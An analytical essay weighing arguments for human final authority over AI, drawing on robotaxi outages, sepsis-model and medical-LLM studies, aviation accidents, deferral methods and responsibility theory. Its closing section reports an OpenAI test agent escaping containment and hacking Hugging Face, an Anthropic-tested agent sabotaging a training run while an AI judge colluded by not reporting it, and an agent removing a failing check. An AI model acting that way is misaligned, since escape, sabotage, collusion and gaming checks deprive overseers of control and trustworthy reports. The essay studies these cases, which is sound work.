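The San Francisco agency is impatient with phrases like "edge case" and "novel challenge", because everyone knows that power cuts and earthquakes will happen. It has a point, since many supposedly unforeseeable situations are foreseeable events that nobody planned for on the right scale. But better planning would not remove all surprises. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a firework display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November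 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars failed to get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Human drivers get stuck in floods and holiday traffic too, so these incidents are better evidence that surprises will keep happening than that people handle them well.

The power cut fits the argument's conclusion badly, because the delays arose when the cars needed an answer from a person. In response, Waymo now lets its staff mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, told a city hearing in March that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

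However, people kept their authority over the fleet as a whole. Waymo's staff decided when to suspend the service, and they now decide when to declare a blackout. Each such decision covers hundreds of cars and can take several minutes without much harm. Waymo's critics complain that the decision to suspend the service came too late, which is a reason to improve human authority at that level rather than give it up.

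### Permission to break the rules

Lawmakers have long accepted that rules written in advance will not suit every situation. Section 91.3 of the American aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, allows the pilot in command to break the general operating rules as far as necessary in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The aviation regulator can ask for a written report afterwards.

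Companies that run American nuclear reactors have a similar power under section 50.54(x) of the nuclear rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed the section in 1982 to make clear that a company may depart from its licence in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect the public, with no obvious alternative within the licence that would protect them equally well. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, a requirement the NRC clarified in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*.

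The NRC's newer rules for reactors let machines enforce limits that engineers have set, but only a person may authorise a departure from them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* allows an automatic system to refuse a demand for more or less power if meeting it could endanger the plant. But a licensed person must still approve any emergency departure from the licence, even at plants whose design does not rely on operators to contain an accident.

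These laws are good evidence that regulators expect surprises and want someone to have discretion. They are weaker evidence that a person will always use that discretion better than a machine, since no machine could have exercised it when the older rules were adopted. The power is also narrow, because it lets a pilot or operator ignore a rule that has become dangerous but does not give them the time or information to find a better alternative.

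### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an AI system was trained on and those in which it is used. A model learns patterns from its training data, and some of those patterns hold only in the places the data came from. Compared with the hospitals that supplied the data, a hospital using the model may have older patients, a different brand of scanner, or staff who order blood tests earlier. The model applies the old patterns anyway, often without any sign that they no longer fit.

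The standard cautionary example is a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The American company Epic Systems released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, reports that when researchers tested the model independently at a large academic hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

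One probable reason for the poor result is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as a warning sign. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's output partly reflected the doctor's opinion.

That model is now outdated as evidence of what AI can do, although more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits.

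The same score still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan's hospital had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while the Emory hospitals in Georgia could set theirs at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Even with the right threshold for each site, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Tuning had reduced the problem, but each hospital still needed to test the model on its own patients.

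Researchers can also create a shift by rewriting exam questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The medicine had not changed, so a model that understood a question should have been able to rule out the wrong answers. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. The two models designed to reason step by step lost the least. All six date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers did not give the altered questions to doctors for comparison.

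A harsher test produced much worse results. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built software agents that try to make a model change a correct answer. An agent chooses from six kinds of alteration, such as adding a distracting story or a physiological impossibility, then reads the reply and tries again, for up to five rounds. In the median model, 94% of initially correct answers became wrong. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed in 69% of cases. Because the agents are persistent opponents, these figures don't show how often an ordinary patient would mislead a model. Most of the models tested also date from 2025.

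Some unfamiliar conditions do little harm to an AI's accuracy. In *MedDialBench* (2026), five models questioned simulated patients before diagnosing them. Accuracy fell by 19 to 31 percentage points when the patients made things up, but did not fall significantly when they spoke incoherently. A patient who invents symptoms can also mislead a doctor.

Many deployed AI systems are therefore less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but how much less depends heavily on the model and on what has changed. A supervisor cannot tell from the general claim whether a patient's mumbling or a new brand of scanner is likely to cause errors.

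### Learning a new environment

Most of these tests measure whether a model can apply what it already knows when circumstances change. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures whether a model can learn something new during the test. Its small, game-like environments come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

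Eight months later the gap had largely closed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

These scores refute the idea that AI can only repeat its training data. They also make it risky to base a lasting rule on what AI could not do last year. But a game gives the player clear information and a chance to recover from a wrong move, while a car that enters deep water may not get a second chance. Sensors on a real road get dirty, and other drivers behave unpredictably. The 30-point difference between Astra's two results is another reason for caution, because it came from a change to the test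 setup, not to the model.

The test also involved a different kind of software from what most hospitals and car companies use. Epic's sepsis model is a statistical formula that does not learn between updates, and a general-purpose model's success at a game does not improve that formula. A hospital could replace the formula with a more adaptable system, but it would have to test that system on its own patients too.

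### Two flights in 2009

On 15 January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took over the controls from the first officer. The airline's procedure for losing both engines assumed a high altitude, but the aircraft was below 3,000 feet, and the crew had time to complete only part of the checklist. Sullenberger switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, long before the checklist called for it. This kept the flight controls supplied with electricity. About three and a half minutes after the collision he landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

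The US National Transportation Safety Board later used a simulator to test whether pilots could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned back immediately succeeded in 8 of 15 usable attempts, although they knew beforehand what would happen. In one more attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the problem, and did not reach the runway. The investigators concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

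The aircraft's computers helped Sullenberger on this flight, which people often cite as proof that a human belongs in command. The Airbus A320 has software that stops a pilot from slowing the plane so much that it stalls, meaning the wings no longer hold it up. Because the software guarded against one of the easiest ways to crash, Sullenberger could concentrate on where to land.

Less than five months later, on 1 June, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The computers received inconsistent readings, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly the aircraft while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the captain returned to the cockpit, but the crew never recognised what was wrong. The aircraft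 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The French investigators found that the sensors on Flight 447 had been giving false readings for only about a minute. The aircraft would probably have stayed safe if the pilots had kept its attitude and engine power roughly as they were. The automation gave up control in unusual conditions, as the argument for human authority recommends, and the pilots' response to the fault then led to the fatal crash.

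Two accidents cannot show how often people succeed in such situations. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and landed safely, but those flights attracted little attention. The accidents are more useful for comparing the information each crew had. Sullenberger's crew knew at once that the engines had failed, and they could see the river in daylight. The Air France crew were in darkness, with instruments that contradicted each other and a stall warning that stopped at very low speeds while the aircraft was still stalled.

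### When to trust an expert's intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when experts' quick judgements deserve trust. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in human judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

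A wholly unfamiliar situation fails the test, because nobody has practised in it. Expert intuition can help only if the situation is a new combination of familiar parts. Sullenberger had never landed an airliner on a river, but he had almost 20,000 hours of flying behind him and had also flown gliders. Controlling the speed of an unpowered descent was familiar to him. The Air France co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. (Pilots who leave most of the flying to the autopilot may also lose skills they once had.)

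Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people can also reason slowly. The operators in Yokkaichi did not need a trained instinct for the AI's odd valve settings, because they could telephone a colleague about them. Slow reasoning is one of the better grounds for trusting people with a new problem, but people can do it only when the process can be delayed.

Few studies directly compare people and AI under the same unfamiliar conditions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) comes close. It tested doctors and language models on judging how urgently patients needed care, and the hardest cases for both were patients' informal posts on an internet forum. Doctors were right 88.1% of the time on average. The models ranged from 69.5% for Google's MedGemma to 89.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A hospital using the weakest model would have good reason to let doctors overrule it, but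 doctors were no more accurate than the strongest model.

The sepsis study supports the same conclusion. When the second Epic model caught a case, its warning typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the hospital. Clinicians still had to decide which warnings were real, because false ones were far more numerous.

### From better judgement to final authority

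Even if people do better than AI in unfamiliar conditions, they should not necessarily decide every case. Suppose 100 of an AI system's 10,000 cases are unfamiliar. A person's accuracy is 30 percentage points higher than the AI's in the unfamiliar cases, but 1 point lower in the familiar ones. A person who decided every case would get 30 more of the unfamiliar ones right than the AI would, and 99 more of the familiar ones wrong.

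In general, putting a person in charge of every decision reduces the number of mistakes only if

*u* × *a* > (1 − *u*) × *b*

where *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, *a* is the person's advantage in those cases, and *b* is the AI's advantage in the others. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. In this example the person would still be the better choice if a mistake in an unfamiliar case did more than 3.3 times as much harm as one in a familiar case, which is plausible for a reactor but less so for a scan that a second doctor will read.

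A person with final authority need not decide every case. A supervisor who stepped in only when conditions were unfamiliar would gain the 30 correct decisions without the 99 mistakes. But someone or something would have to recognise those conditions in time, and it is far from certain that the AI could.

The argument is strongest when limited to particular tasks and present systems. It is strong where the AI cannot adapt on the spot and a trained person has time to investigate, as a doctor often does after a sepsis alert, and for decisions about a whole fleet, such as taking robotaxis off the road in a storm. It is weak for a remote worker confirming one dark junction after another, and it fails completely for braking in the next half-second.

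An argument for permanent human authority would need a reason to think people will always cope better with the unfamiliar. The gaps that training data always have are not a sufficient reason, because every person's experience has gaps too. Combining people and machines may remain useful even if machines become better on average, since the two can fail in different ways. That would justify a second opinion, but not necessarily human authority over the final decision. Using this argument to give people final authority therefore requires comparing them with the AI at the task in question, and repeating the comparison when either the software or the training changes.

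## The argument from recognising incompetence

A supervisor can step in when an AI system is out of its depth only if someone notices that it is. Another argument for human authority starts from this problem:

1. Whoever has final authority must notice when a decision is beyond their competence, so that they can stop or get help.
2. AI systems often fail to notice this.
3. A person must therefore be able to notice it for them, and must have the authority to act.

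Hospitals already apply the first step of the argument to people. They let junior doctors treat patients partly because they expect these doctors to call a senior colleague when unsure. A junior doctor who never asked for help would be dangerous, even with a better than average record.

The argument involves three different abilities. Its second step denies that AI can reliably detect its own limits, and its third assumes that people can detect the AI's limits. If the first step is true, people with final authority also need to be able to detect their own limits.

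It matters who notices the AI's failure. Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for a person taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, which they consider more demanding, the person has to find the faulty output and decide whether to override it.

### Calibration

An AI system can pass its difficult cases to a person (researchers call this deferral) only if something distinguishes them from the easy ones. The usual signal is a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 attached to each answer. The score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For every value *p*:

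P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

So 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct.

To be useful, confidence scores must be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. About 8 in every 1,000 women in the Swedish screening trial had cancer. Software that labelled every scan healthy with 99.2% confidence would be perfectly calibrated there, but its scores would not help anyone choose which scans a radiologist should read.

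The Brier score rewards both qualities. It takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it, and averages the result over all answers. An answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better.

Developers can correct a badly calibrated confidence score by checking it against past cases. If answers with 95% confidence turned out to be right 85% of the time, the software can display 85% instead. This correction can fail after a distribution shift, when new cases no longer resemble the old ones.

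Another check examines the input instead of the answer. The software measures how much a new case differs from its training data and flags the case if the difference is too large. This would easily catch a photograph of a wrist sent to software for chest X-rays. It might miss a chest X-ray from a new brand of scanner, which can look ordinary and still cause errors. It might also flag a patient whose unusual pacemaker doesn't affect the diagnosis. Self-driving software can similarly check whether the road and weather are within the car's operational design domain, the conditions its engineers designed it for.

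### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Once a system has a confidence score, its designers need to decide how low the score must be before a person takes over. The computer scientist C.K. Chow published the standard answer in 1970. Count the cost of a mistake as 1 and the cost of deferring as *d*. If the system is right with probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Under Chow's rule, the system should therefore defer whenever

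1 − *p* > *d*

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and deferring to a person carries a penalty of 0.10. The system should then defer whenever its chance of error is above 0.10. It is 95% confident in an answer, which puts its estimated chance of error at 0.05, so it acts. But the case belongs to an unfamiliar group in which the system is right only 80% of the time. The real chance of error is 0.20, so it should have deferred. Over 1,000 such cases, the expected penalty is 200 for acting and 100 for deferring. The rule is sound, but it fails when the confidence score is wrong.

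Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to deferring in every case, although people find some cases much harder than others. If the person would get 25% of these unfamiliar cases wrong, the penalty for deferring should be at least 0.25 per case, and the system should act after all.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) addressed this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Their method needs past cases for which both the correct answer and the person's decision are known. The model treats "defer" as one more answer it can give, and it learns from the results of the whole team, including the person's mistakes. In effect, it defers when

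*h* − *c* > *m*

where *h* is the person's chance of being right in this case, *m* is the machine's, and *c* is the extra cost of asking. If the machine has an 80% chance of being right and the person 75%, the machine keeps the case. If the person's chance is 95% and asking costs 0.05, the person gets it.

The method needs a good record of the people concerned, and that record goes out of date. A hospital may hire new radiologists, or its current ones may get better at reading a certain kind of scan. A model trained on a rested radiologist's decisions may defer to an exhausted one.

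CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, was an early medical system of this kind. For each score that an existing diagnostic AI could give, it learned from past cases whether the AI or clinicians had been more reliable. On old British mammograms, compared with the usual two readers and an arbitrator, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. These figures were calculated from clinicians' past decisions, on the assumption that clinicians would decide the same way after the AI deferred to them.

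### How well current models recognise their limits

In psychology, metacognition means knowledge of what one knows. Griot and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, tested it in twelve models using MetaMedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some questions had no correct option, and others were unanswerable. The models often answered these confidently instead of choosing "none of the above" or "I don't know".

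Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results on the same 1,373 questions for gpt-4.1-nano, a small older model, and gpt-5.5, a much stronger one:

| | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

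The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 23 percentage points to 6. But gpt-5.5 still failed to recognise nearly half of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence remained high when it was wrong.

A model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still rarely choose to abstain. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 medical questions. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. The researchers then replaced each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, half as often as the older GPT-4o. (The wording may have put some models off, because the questions still contained enough information. Only the right option was missing.)

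GPT-5's confidence scores were more useful than its choices. Its average confidence fell to 69% on the altered questions, and only 18.6% of its responses were wrong and had a confidence score of at least 80%. Sending every answer below 80% confidence to a doctor would have caught about three-quarters of its mistakes. The doctor would probably also have received many ordinary questions, since GPT-5's confidence on those averaged only slightly above 80%.

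The best models' calibration is now close to a person's in at least one test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 new questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been in a particular place, such as what colour a kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Random guessing among four options with 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than guessing. One volunteer is too small a sample to represent people in general.

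Larger models in the same family were usually better calibrated in this test. However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models were not necessarily better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, where a supervisor most needs the score to be right.

Part of the problem is how developers measure progress. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that most tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, which encourages overconfidence during training. Their test subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise a refusal to answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong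 one more often than it declined to answer.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right, the lowest rate, but it got fewer questions right than Fable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by often declining to answer, so a hospital should also check how many cases it would leave for staff.

Developers can make a model decline questions more or less often. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. It also found "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Opus 5, stated an answer confidently although it was unsure.

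The second step of the argument is therefore still true of many models, but less so than in 2025. Most of this evidence comes from written questions, and it shows little about how well the software in a scanner or a car recognises its limits.

### When the AI defers to a clinician

Calculations like those for CoDoC assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case will decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Selective prediction means showing the AI's output only when it is likely to help.

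The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states who care for patients with acute respiratory failure, or severe difficulty breathing. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each is treated differently, and a patient may have more than one of them. The clinicians treated nine written cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. In the other six, software scored the likelihood of each condition. Of the clinicians, 125 were randomly chosen to see every score. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores most likely to mislead them.

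The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and added a few correct ones because no real system would choose perfectly. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to deferral, not how well software can decide when to defer. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or likely to mislead:

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
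|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated despite having the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Automation bias caused the fall from 62% to 50%. Withholding the bad scores eliminated almost all the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still left as many sick patients untreated as when they saw the bad scores, and significantly more than when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

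Some clinicians may have taken the AI's silence to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the rate of untreated illness rose by 2 percentage points when the AI deferred, compared with 13 points among the others. That suggests training could help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

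The benefit of withholding is less certain than the harm. The researchers statistically compared each AI group only with unaided decisions, so they did not test whether the rise from 50% to 55% could be due to chance. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may have affected decisions on the later ones.

The experiment complicates both sides of the argument about authority. Clinicians did worse with a bad AI than without one, so they could not be relied on to notice its errors. But even when the software withheld nearly all of its errors, they did not return to their unaided performance. A hospital that wants to use deferral would need to test the deferral message, the training and the staff together.

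### Spotting a fluent wrong answer

A supervisor often has to find errors without any warning from the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers to judge a language model's answers to 48 difficult two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model, a version of GPT-4, was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its actual accuracy was 75%. After reading its reasoning, they spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without using AI.

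The research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted all the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed one claim in an answer took this as support for its conclusion. But a wrong answer about surgery may still contain several true statements about anatomy.

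Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers, though two others did very badly. The group is too small to prove that seeing the model's answers lowered anyone's score. None of the participants was chosen for expertise, and a surgeon would presumably have done better on the surgical questions.

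In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people discussed questions with a model. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options were right more often when the model was wrong, although their accuracy over all questions did not improve significantly. Making people consider the other answer may therefore help them notice errors, if an organisation can spare the extra time.

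A supervisor who forms an opinion first has something to compare the AI's answer with. In the German screening programme, for example, an alert appears only when the AI's answer differs from a judgement the radiologist has already made. A plant operator can check the AI's valve settings against an independent pressure gauge. Someone who receives a fluent summary of a patient's history and has no time to open the records has nothing to compare it with.

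Asking the same AI again is a poor substitute for an independent check, because it can repeat the same mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small open model answer each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions but were wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

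Wang and colleagues then gave the model documents chosen to contradict its answer. It abandoned wrong unanimous answers 14% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. They combined this with a check on whether the eight explanations supported each other, which let them set a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. With a permitted error rate of 15%, the system answered 55% of the questions that had unanimous answers and got 9% of those wrong. But the guarantee applies only if new questions come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, so it does not cover unfamiliar conditions.

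### Experts who are unaware of their own limits

People with final authority also need to know when to ask for help. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) gave 118 American physicians four written cases. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

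Similarly, in Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians working without AI got 38% of the treatment decisions in the table above wrong, but rated the difficulty of the cases at just 1.17 on a scale from 1 ("not at all difficult") to 4. Clinicians who find a case easy are unlikely to call a colleague.

These results weaken the argument's third step. They don't show that AI is better than experts at recognising its limits, because no study cited here gave both the same cases and compared their confidence. But if overconfidence disqualifies an AI from having final authority, an overconfident doctor needs some check too. Hospitals already have checks that don't rely on a surgeon's own sense of when to stop, such as requiring second opinions and restricting which operations the surgeon may perform.

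### Who decides who decides

If software could accurately estimate both its own chance of error and the person's, it could assign each case to whichever was more likely to be right. The argument from recognising incompetence would then seem to support giving the machine authority, at least over who decides each case.

Such software would have power over its supervisors because it would decide which cases they saw, and they would have little chance of finding mistakes in the rest. A system that learns to defer may also keep a case because it predicts that the person would get it wrong. If the person cannot take the case back, the system has final authority over it, even though it hands over many others.

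However, a hospital can let the software sort the scans while still allowing radiologists to open and reread any of them, so that people keep the authority to reassign cases.

People also have to set the penalty for deferring, because it depends on how they value different harms. In the earlier example, a system with 95% confidence acted because the penalty was 0.10. If the hospital decides that a missed illness is three times as bad, relative to a doctor's time, the penalty falls to about 0.033 and the same system must defer. Better calibration would make the 95% more accurate, but people would still have to decide how many hours of a doctor's time are worth spending to prevent one missed illness.

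A right to take cases back is of little use to people who cannot tell which ones to take back. They can partly solve this by checking a random sample of the cases the machine kept. If its stated confidence is 95% but it is right only 80% of the time, a sample of 100 such answers will contain about 20 errors instead of 5. That difference is enough to reveal a problem, even if nobody could have spotted the individual errors at the time. But the checkers need a reliable source of the right answers, such as biopsies or later scans.

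Random checks are much less effective for rare conditions. If 1% of cases are unfamiliar, a sample of 500 will contain about five of them, and a system that gets 20% of them wrong will make about one error in those five. The checkers could easily overlook that error or blame it on bad luck. They would learn more by choosing cases from new equipment, unusual patients or days when something else went wrong. Choosing those cases requires people who know where the AI is likely to make mistakes.

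## The argument from responsibility

Another argument for human authority is based on responsibility and does not depend on people being better than AI at anything. Courts, regulators and employers can hold people to account for an AI system's mistakes, including mistakes those people had no way of spotting. Someone must answer for serious harm, and an AI cannot, because nobody can punish it, collect damages from it or take away a licence it cares about. Authority over dangerous decisions should belong to those who can answer for them, and therefore to people.

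Answering for harm can mean explaining it, accepting blame or punishment for it, or paying for it. These can fall to different parties. An insurer pays for a crash without being to blame, and a driver imprisoned for a crash may have no money to compensate the victims. Each premise of the argument is more convincing for some of these meanings than for others.

### Responsibility gaps

People sometimes accept that nobody is to blame for an accident. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control for anyone to hold them responsible, so society absorbs the loss.

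Matthias thought learning machines would make such cases common. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. But a learning machine changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. If responsibility requires knowledge and control, no person can fairly be blamed, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

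In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a stronger conclusion about autonomous weapons. He argued that armies should not use them, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that they could not predict all its choices, and the officer who sent it did not pick the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it cannot suffer.

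Both arguments move too quickly from the fact that no one could predict a particular act to the conclusion that no one is to blame for it. A hospital may be unable to predict which patient its software will misdiagnose, yet know that the software misdiagnoses about 2 in every 100. If the hospital uses the software anyway, it has knowingly taken that risk and can answer for the decision. Matthias partly agrees in a footnote, accepting that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Many current systems are also easier to test than his lift. Epic's sepsis model, for example, does not learn between updates, so a hospital can test the same version that its doctors will use.

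Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. In 2022 Peter Königs asked for a clearer account of when they occur, and found two reasons for fearing them, their practical consequences and the rules of war, unpersuasive. In the same year John Danaher argued that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option seriously wrongs someone, and the person who chooses has to live with it. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, a doctor who lets a machine choose may avoid years of guilt. Danaher's argument is weaker for ordinary errors, such as a misread scan, which involve no tragic choice. Staff who feel no responsibility for such an error have less reason to find out why it happened.

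The premise that someone must answer is therefore most secure when answering means explaining what happened and compensating those harmed. A patient who has had a needless lung operation needs money and an account of what went wrong, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

### Accountability asymmetry

People who misuse their authority may lose their job, reputation or freedom, and they know this before they act. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues that software faces no comparable pressure. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down a model after an accident, but this prospect does not deter the model because it has no career to protect. The paper uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which software selects the action and the people and organisations around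 it bear the consequences.

In one of his examples, an AI agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent could get the program to finish by loosening an accuracy limit or removing the check that revealed the fault. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk disciplinary action. If the agent did it, the laboratory might also suffer, and might be more careful afterwards, but something else has to stop the agent from taking the shortcut.

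An AI can predict the consequences of an action without having any stake in them. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might develop an interest in their own survival or reputation. He thinks deliberately giving them such an interest would be risky, because a system that feared punishment might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

Software is also easy to blame for what people did. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, and nobody directed each one. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, had reduced its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed.

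DeBardeleben concludes that an AI should have less unreviewed authority when its actions can do more harm and are harder to undo. An assistant that only summarises logs needs few controls, but an agent that can change a simulation and submit it needs checks before it acts. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. A person or an independent system may review sensitive actions. But a second AI is not always independent. In simulated tests by Anthropic that DeBardeleben cites, an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that shared its objection declined to report it.

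DeBardeleben gives no measurements of how much the fear of consequences improves people's work, and he concedes that this pressure is often weak. But his practical advice does not depend on it. A hospital would want a second check on a pump that could deliver a fatal drug dose, even if the pump's software feared punishment.

### From answering to deciding

The premise that authority should belong to those who can be held responsible has a basis in fairness, because people should not be held responsible for more than they have authority over. But people also should not have authority over decisions they are unable to make well, and a person whom a court can punish may lack that ability.

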